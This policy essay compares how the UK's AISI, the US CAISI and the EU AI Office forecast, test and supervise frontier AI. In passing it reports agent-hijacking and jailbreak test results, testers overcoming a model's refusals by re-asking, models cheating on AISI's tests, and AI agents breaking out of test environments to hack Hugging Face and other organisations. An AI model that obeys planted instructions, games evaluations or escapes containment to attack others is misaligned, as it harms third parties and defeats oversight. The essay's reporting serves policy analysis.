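In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the same pace for some abilities the following month. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate tests of software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period, which makes it less likely that the faster pace was peculiar to AISI's own tasks.

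Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test set had too few long tasks to measure such long horizons accurately. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even on the small budget.

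### One indicator worked through

Suppose models can reliably do tasks that take an expert 8 hours, about a working day, and ministers want a law in force before models can do tasks that take 40 hours, a working week. Task length has to double 2.32 times (the base-2 logarithm of 40/8) to grow from 8 hours to 40. The government therefore has about 9 months to bring the law into force if task length doubles every 4 months, or about 16 months if it doubles every 7.

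If task length doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI measured, it has about 11 months. If the bill also takes 19 months to pass, as the Online Safety Bill did, ministers would have to introduce it when models reach the task length in the last column below for the law to be ready when they reach 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Time from 8 to 40 hours | Task length 19 months after the 8-hour mark | When to introduce the bill |
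|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Round figure for illustration | 9.3 months | 215 hours | At 1.5 hours |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 10.9 months | 132 hours | At 2.4 hours |
| 7 months | METR's rate, quoted by AISI in October 2025 | 16.3 months | 53 hours | At 6.1 hours |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 18.6 months | 41 hours | At 7.7 hours |

If ministers waited to introduce the bill until models could do a working day's work, the law would be only slightly late at the November 2025 rate. At the February 2026 rate, it would pass about eight months after models reached the 40-hour mark. To be on time at that rate, ministers would have to introduce the bill when models could do only two and a half hours' work, and a test of the best model might not look very alarming at that point. This is the strongest practical reason to track the trend as well as the latest score.

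The calculation also shows that such plans can quickly go out of date, even without a dramatic advance in any model. In the three months between AISI's two estimates, the time available fell from nearly 19 months to 11. A sensible government would plan for the faster rates and check them often. It could also legislate for powers that take effect only when AI reaches a stated level, so that Parliament would not have to guess the date.

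The 40-hour mark is arbitrary, though, and would need an argument to connect it to a particular danger. AISI says its trend does not predict when AI will reach any given threshold or how well it would do against defended networks. Its published task set also could not show that a model had reached 40 hours, because the longest task takes 12 hours. The institute has to keep building longer tests, or the indicator will stop working before the event it is meant to warn of.

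### How soon everyone has the same ability

The time horizon concerns the best models, whose developers can monitor users and block those who misuse them. Developers lack that control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whose safeguards users can often remove. Defenders therefore also need to know how long open-weight models take to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 with no team credited, put the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

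AISI gave the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the same tests as closed models to find which earlier closed model each one matched. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap of 4 months. On the simulated company network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has few such networks.

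The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. It sometimes refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. If the delay holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability will appear between about March and June 2027. This projection is rough and rests on one measurement, but a hospital's IT department could use it to plan when to have its weaknesses fixed.

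The delay might not hold. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before the large jump of April 2026, and AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. Later in July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested a new Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well below the most recent leaders on hacking. This fits a delay of several months but doesn't show whether the delay is growing or shrinking.

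The two indicators are more useful together. If the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow from 8 hours to 40 in about 11 months. If open-weight models follow 4 to 7 months later, anyone will be able to use that ability 15 to 18 months after the starting point. A bill introduced at the start that took 19 months to pass would become law only after that.

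### Can anyone check the forecasts?

The October 2025 study is easier to check than a vague prediction that AI will transform society, because it set out what would count as progress on each weakness. A year later, some of the evidence is available. A common objection to this kind of work is that nobody can check it until it is too late to matter, which is a fair criticism of vague predictions.

The clearest result is on long tasks. AISI wrote that people still had the advantage on tasks of more than a few hours, but that this could change soon. It was right, but the trend it quoted turned out to be too slow. Using METR's doubling time of 7 months, AISI expected models to complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2030. If the 4.2-month doubling time that it calculated in 2026 continues, models will reach that point in about spring 2028, almost two years earlier than an official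 relying on the original figure would have expected. The comparison is approximate because the newer rate is for 80% reliability.

Original insight from AI has also come faster than the experts' doubts suggested. Most of those interviewed had agreed that the lack of it was a major shortcoming. In early December 2026, the LessWrong writer djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematics is a favourable case because a proof is much easier to check than a business strategy or a theory of history. The experts may still be right about fields where it takes years to learn whether an idea is good.

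The evidence on messy environments is mixed. In 2025 AISI's example was a Claude model that ran a vending machine but failed to make a profit. By July 2026, as AISI's incident showed, an agent could sustain an attack on a real software project over the open internet, though the attack failed. The models that solved Zero Energy also coped well with obstacles, but only in a simulation.

Reliability has improved on some tasks. Mythos Preview has a perfect record on AISI's six longest hacking tasks, which would have been hard to imagine when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. But models still cheat on AISI's tests, so a manager could not yet leave a model unsupervised just because it usually completes its tasks.

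The other two weaknesses are harder to measure. For tasks that are difficult to check, AISI suggested watching for AI wins in contests with human judges, such as essay prizes. The doubling time and the open-weight delay do not measure progress on these tasks, because both come from hacking tests, where success is easy to verify. For learning on the job, AISI suggested watching whether methods that let models update themselves move from the laboratory into real products, but it did not say how widespread they would have to be to count.

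Other lists of indicators have also gone out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) gave decision makers a table of things to monitor, with the current state of each and what progress would signal. It described the best models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The indicator was sensible, but a minister reading the table seven months later would have been badly misinformed about how well the best models performed.

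So this work can be checked, at least in part, and where the result is clear, the forecasters mostly underestimated how much would happen and how soon. That should worry ministers more than a record of false alarms would. But the record covers only one year and a handful of indicators, and AISI's summary gave a date for only one of them. The team could make its work much easier to judge by attaching a date and a probability to each forecast. Most of its output is private briefing, so officials would have to track the forecasts' accuracy themselves.

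## The case for a standards and national-security body: the United States

The British government wants its institute to test models and warn ministers about coming developments, while the US government has asked its own for something closer to a service to industry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is meant to be AI companies' point of contact in Washington. It helps them agree on ways to measure and secure their products, tests models for a few serious dangers, and monitors Chinese AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards.

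### What its supporters want

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the official mandate, which describes the body as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government". The body is to help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems, including for backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider take control), and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

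President Trump gave the reasoning in a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He credited America's lead in AI to its talent, its industry and a refusal to stifle innovation with heavy regulation, but accepted that advanced AI raises new questions of national security. On this view, the government should learn about those dangers by working with the companies. A single contact point also spares developers from dealing separately with every agency interested in AI. Officials can sign or rewrite a voluntary agreement much faster than Congress can pass a law.

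### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction in November 2023, the same month Britain opened its own. In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, described the institute's work as developing guidelines, engaging with business and civil society, and cooperating with allies. Like Britain's, it was not a regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release.

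The institute nearly closed after the change of president. In February, Fortune (2025) reported that its staff faced threatened job cuts. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of several people who defended the institute, argued that closing it would not make American companies more competitive. The administration kept it and renamed it CAISI in June. Although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone, Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026).

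Some safety advocates were relieved. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on emerging technology, took the new focus on security flaws and model evaluation as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as compatible. He asked Congress to give CAISI enough resources and authority for this work.

CAISI was renamed again in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though NIST's website still uses both names. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts find "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate.

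### The tasks it has been given

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, recommended more than 90 actions and named NIST in over 25 of them. A briefing by NIST (2026) lists those that shape CAISI's work:

- build and maintain evaluations of AI risks to national security
- study frontier models from China and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they follow Communist Party talking points and censorship
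- support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models
- publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations
- help to create security standards for AI data centres

The same briefing lists "track strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI" as one of CAISI's focus areas. This is the closest CAISI comes to the work of the British institute's Strategic Awareness team, but it is narrower because it focuses on who is ahead. A minister preparing for AI that can hack into hospitals needs to know when it will arrive, regardless of who builds it.

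Later directives have mostly given the new work to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, does not mention CAISI and only requires other departments to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a draft from May and describes the consultation requirement as a late addition.

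CAISI also lacks a firm basis in law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out its responsibilities. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would set out those responsibilities and authorise funding. A committee vote is an early step, and for now a commerce secretary can reshape CAISI as easily as a British minister reshaped AISI.

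### Money, leaders and access to models

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published on 8 November. It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher as director, then reversed the decision within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). NIST's head has also served as acting director since then.

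CAISI has much better access to models than its budget would suggest. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. CAISI had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments (AI Law Wiki, 2026), so officials can use secret knowledge of weapons or hacking methods without revealing it to the companies.

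Under the usual terms described in NIST's briefing, CAISI sees models before and after release and shares its results with the developer in confidence. The developer also waives its terms of service so that CAISI staff can try to jailbreak the model.

CAISI stretches its budget by having outsiders build some of its tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that sells testing tools to governments and businesses, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem under a research agreement with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its 600 questions, which cover chemistry with both harmless and dangerous applications. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and accuracy was generally around 50%, rising to about 67% for the best models. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous.

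The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said officials must analyse the results and decide how to respond. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on CAISI having enough experts to notice a poorly designed test, and a body this small may not have them in every field.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known report, released on 30 September 2025, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. It responded to the Action Plan's instruction to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities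 and federal agencies. Private benchmarks are useful because developers can't train their models on the questions.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's for similar performance across 13 benchmarks, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper model as GPT-5 mini.

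The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking test, evaluators plant malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working, then check whether the agent obeys them. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey than agents based on American frontier models. In the simulation, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

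CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, a measure of adoption rather than quality.

In the announcement, Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went well beyond these results by declaring that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking result is a good reason for a company not to let one of these DeepSeek models handle its email, but it is no evidence against a French or Canadian model, or a later Chinese one. The choice of questions also favoured the conclusion. A benchmark designed to detect Chinese propaganda will mostly miss other political slants, and a buyer in Brazil might want to know just as much about the slant of American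 models.

Still, CAISI's measurements can be sound whatever gloss a politician puts on them, and its later work on Chinese models has been careful. When NIST tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, it reproduced one of the developer's results to rule out errors in its own set-up. It then compared the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report with others it had left out, which is a good way to catch a company showing only its best scores. In a study of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the problem.

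CAISI has also published findings that don't fit the official message. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly available hijacking attack that CAISI tried, and NIST judged it probably more robust than other open-weight models. CAISI would probably not have published this if its only aim were to discredit Chinese AI.

### The secret framework of August 2026

Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary process for reviewing powerful models. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. CISA is the civilian cyber defence agency.

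Under the order, a developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before showing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The May draft had allowed 90 days, according to BGR, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

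The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it discussed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Only participating companies were to see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

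The administration has not given a full explanation. The order requires the hacking benchmark to be classified but doesn't require anyone to publish the rest. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that some secrecy may be unavoidable, since attackers could use a detailed benchmark to assess and improve their own systems. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but not to hide how long a review takes, who can take part, or what a company can do if it disagrees with the result.

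Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also describes why companies might not feel entirely free to refuse. In June the government had placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security.

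The voluntary design still has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the process could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The criteria cover only hacking, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall outside the review.

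The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already hold security clearances and don't rely on AI companies for funding. This would use up part of a 30-day window, but it would let outsiders trust a result they are not allowed to see.

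### Who tests what

In March 2026 NIST still described CAISI as the "central hub" for model testing across the government. CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, through which agencies share expertise and findings. The June order then put the NSA in charge of the most sensitive cyber judgements. A presidential memorandum three days later gave further security work to the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

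| Body | Part in testing frontier AI |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Unclassified tests of American and foreign models; agreements with developers; chairs TRAINS |
| NSA | Classified assessment of hacking ability; decides which models the June order covers |
| Defense Department | Member of TRAINS; works with industry on securing AI and data centres, which may include joint testing |
| Energy Department | Member of TRAINS; shares the same security work with industry |
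| Homeland Security, including CISA | Member of TRAINS; helps to design the classified process and protects civilian networks |

There is a good case for splitting the work among agencies. NIST has relationships with industry and experience in measurement, while the NSA knows which hacking methods foreign governments use and can't share most of that knowledge with a civilian office. Agencies with nuclear or biological expertise are better placed to judge whether a chatbot's answer on those subjects is dangerous.

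But the split in the table is less settled than it looks. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that in May the White House was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Officials also have informal influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not directly oversee testing, but he was the contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A single point of contact was supposed to make it clear which office to call, but a developer with a worrying test result could still reasonably be unsure.

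### Can one body serve industry and judge it?

CAISI depends on companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them. Car safety works differently, as the Associated Press pointed out. The federal road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers must meet, and a carmaker can't keep its models out of the tests by refusing to cooperate.

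Defenders of the American approach can reasonably argue that companies are likely to be franker with a partner that can't fine them, and that a developer can fix a flaw CAISI reports in private before attackers learn of it. The alternative may also be worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI otherwise rest on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they have selected. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, perhaps because it values outside testing or because it prefers this kind of tester to a regulator.

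CAISI's publications are a better guide to the problem than anyone's motives. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, raised the reported halt with two senior White House officials.

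CAISI still publishes some of its research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. Since June it has released an assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint report with AISI on Kimi K3, both among China's best models. NIST also lists new CAISI guidance on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users, open for comment until February 2027. The list contains no new report on an American frontier model, so the public cannot use it to learn about the weaknesses of American models, which far more Americans use than Chinese ones.

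Commercial pressure may explain some of this, but CAISI's mandate probably matters more. The centre is supposed to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards and to resist foreign regulation of American products. A frank public report on a dangerous American model would give foreign regulators evidence for the rules CAISI is meant to oppose. Officials have also asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear this will lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

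Obernolte's bill would help with only part of this. A basis in law would make CAISI harder to abolish or redirect, and more money would let it test more models. But CAISI would still not have to publish its findings about American companies unless Congress wrote that duty into the law.

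## The case for a supervisor with legal powers: the European Union

Neither CAISI nor AISI can stop a developer from selling a model, even after finding a dangerous flaw in it. The case for the European approach is that a public body should be able to act on the dangers it finds, and that companies answer questions more carefully when ignoring them is expensive. The European Union has given this job to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

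The Office's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

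These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment did not change the date for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

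### The powers, from a letter to a recall

The Commission can start by using Article 91 of the Act to request the documents a developer has to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must give a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the developer's answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first showing that the answers were inadequate. The developer must provide access to the model, which may include its source code.

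The Commission spelled out what "access" means in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted less than two weeks before enforcement began. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the trained parameters that determine how the model behaves), the computers that host it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off any logging of what the evaluators do, which should stop the company from learning the test questions.

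Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it needs people who can carry out a convincing evaluation before it can use that power. If a developer offers commitments of its own, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

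A recall would not remove the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and withdrawing a closed model from Europe would not stop an attacker elsewhere from using it against a European hospital. The threat of a fine may therefore matter more than that of a recall, because the fine is based on the company's worldwide sales.

Under Article 101 the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same maximum applies to withholding information or access, ignoring a corrective measure and breaking the Act's other rules, although Christoph gives 1% for the first of these. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least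 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The July regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before all this is finished if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

### How a qualified alert works

The Act also gives the Office two sources of early warning. First, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the Office should hear about such a model before the public does. Second, the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, advises the Office on systemic risks and on how to evaluate models. The panel can also send the Office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

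Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that the model meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground is useful if a developer has not reported its model, or if a model is unusually capable for the computing power used to train it.

An alert has to name a contact at the developer and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It also needs a simple majority of the members, under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means 31 votes. If the panel lacks the facts to make its case, a third of the members can authorise a request for the Commission to get them from the developer, but the Office may refuse.

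Under Article 90, once the Commission has an alert, it "may" use its powers to look into the matter after informing the member states' board, but it does not have to. The Office must tell the board about any measure that follows. An alert would still be awkward to ignore, because it would be a written record of why a majority of the EU's chosen experts were concerned.

This is narrower than the work of AISI's Strategic Awareness team. An alert has to concern a particular model, so the panel could not send one just because the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete is doubling every few months. It could raise the trend in its ordinary advice, which carries less weight. The threshold of 10^25 calculations is closer to an indicator, because lawmakers chose it in advance as a sign that a model might be dangerous. But it measures the amount of computation used to train a model and doesn't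 directly measure the model's abilities.

The panel does not seem to have sent an alert. It had first met only recently when enforcement began, and accounts of the Office's first enforcement steps mention no alert. It may have sent one confidentially, since alerts go through a secure channel and Article 90 does not require anyone to publish them.

### Who does the work

In June 2026 the Commission's head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had over 140 staff. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A few weeks later, Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, perhaps leaving out some support staff. At the end of July the Associated Press reported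 that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

The Office is less well equipped for supervision than the total suggests. The European Commission lists six units, and judging by their names, only "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance" mainly supervise companies. The others deal with robotics, innovation, health and AI for the good of society.

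The Office took a long time to fill its senior posts. In December 2025, about a year and a half after the Office opened, the Commission chose the safety unit's first permanent head, Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, arrived only as enforcement was starting. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, Abate studies how to verify and control systems whose behaviour is partly random, a useful background for advising on testing AI models.

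The Office plans to buy in much of its testing expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six parts, five of which cover one danger each:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber attacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society

For each of these, the contractors are to hold workshops with the Office to work out how the harm could come about and what level of risk should cause concern. They will then build evaluation tools for the Commission's private use, according to the European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of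 the best qualified people, because the leading private testing firms often work for the developers.

### What the Office has done with its powers

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Until then, Mätzler had found the Office "very cooperative".

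Virkkunen described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some leading developers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been talking closely with them. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

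The requests came soon after two serious incidents. In July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models hacked three other organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the first hack from a company blog post and urged the Office to be more active. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so the complaint may be about the timing of that notice.

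By September the Commission had begun to talk publicly about its strongest power, which is to recall a model. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could do this in extreme cases, and that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster Euronews, says that the Office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic over the two incidents, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. These may be the August requests, since they cover the same subjects.

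It is unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from a testing environment, and lawyers disagree, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The doubt presumably arises because the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market. I think the Commission can reasonably answer that some of the Act's duties start during a model's development, and that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship. But if the Commission loses this argument, its powers will be weakest during testing, when some of the worst failures so far have happened.

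All of this falls under Article 91. Reports of the Office's work up to early December describe no compulsory evaluations, corrective measures or fines for developers of general-purpose models.

### Objections and replies

Many people who want the Office to succeed think it is too small. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone.

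Hiring them would be difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, far below what AI companies were paying. Applicants must be EU citizens and usually wait months for a decision, and some take other jobs in the meantime. At least two of the Office's staff left for AISI that year.

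The Office can reply that it does not have to do everything itself. The Act makes developers assess their own models, and contractors and the scientific panel can help to check the results. Employees can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model have their own complaints channel. This would let a small team concentrate on the most worrying cases. But somebody in the Office still has to recognise a poor evaluation or a misleading answer, and access to a model's weights is of little use without engineers who know what to do with them. I find this the most convincing objection to the Office.

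Others worry that the procedure is too slow for the technology. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law's duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If open-weight models match the hacking ability of the best closed ones in 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimated, anyone could have the equivalent of a dangerous model before the Commission finished its case against the developer. Politics may cause further delay, since the EU's fines on American technology companies have already annoyed President Trump, McNeil noted.

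Interim measures and binding commitments are meant to deal with this, though the Commission has yet to show that it can use either quickly against an AI developer. An investigation can also change a company's behaviour long before any fine. Christoph thinks the early platform cases had this effect, because other companies saw that the Commission was serious.
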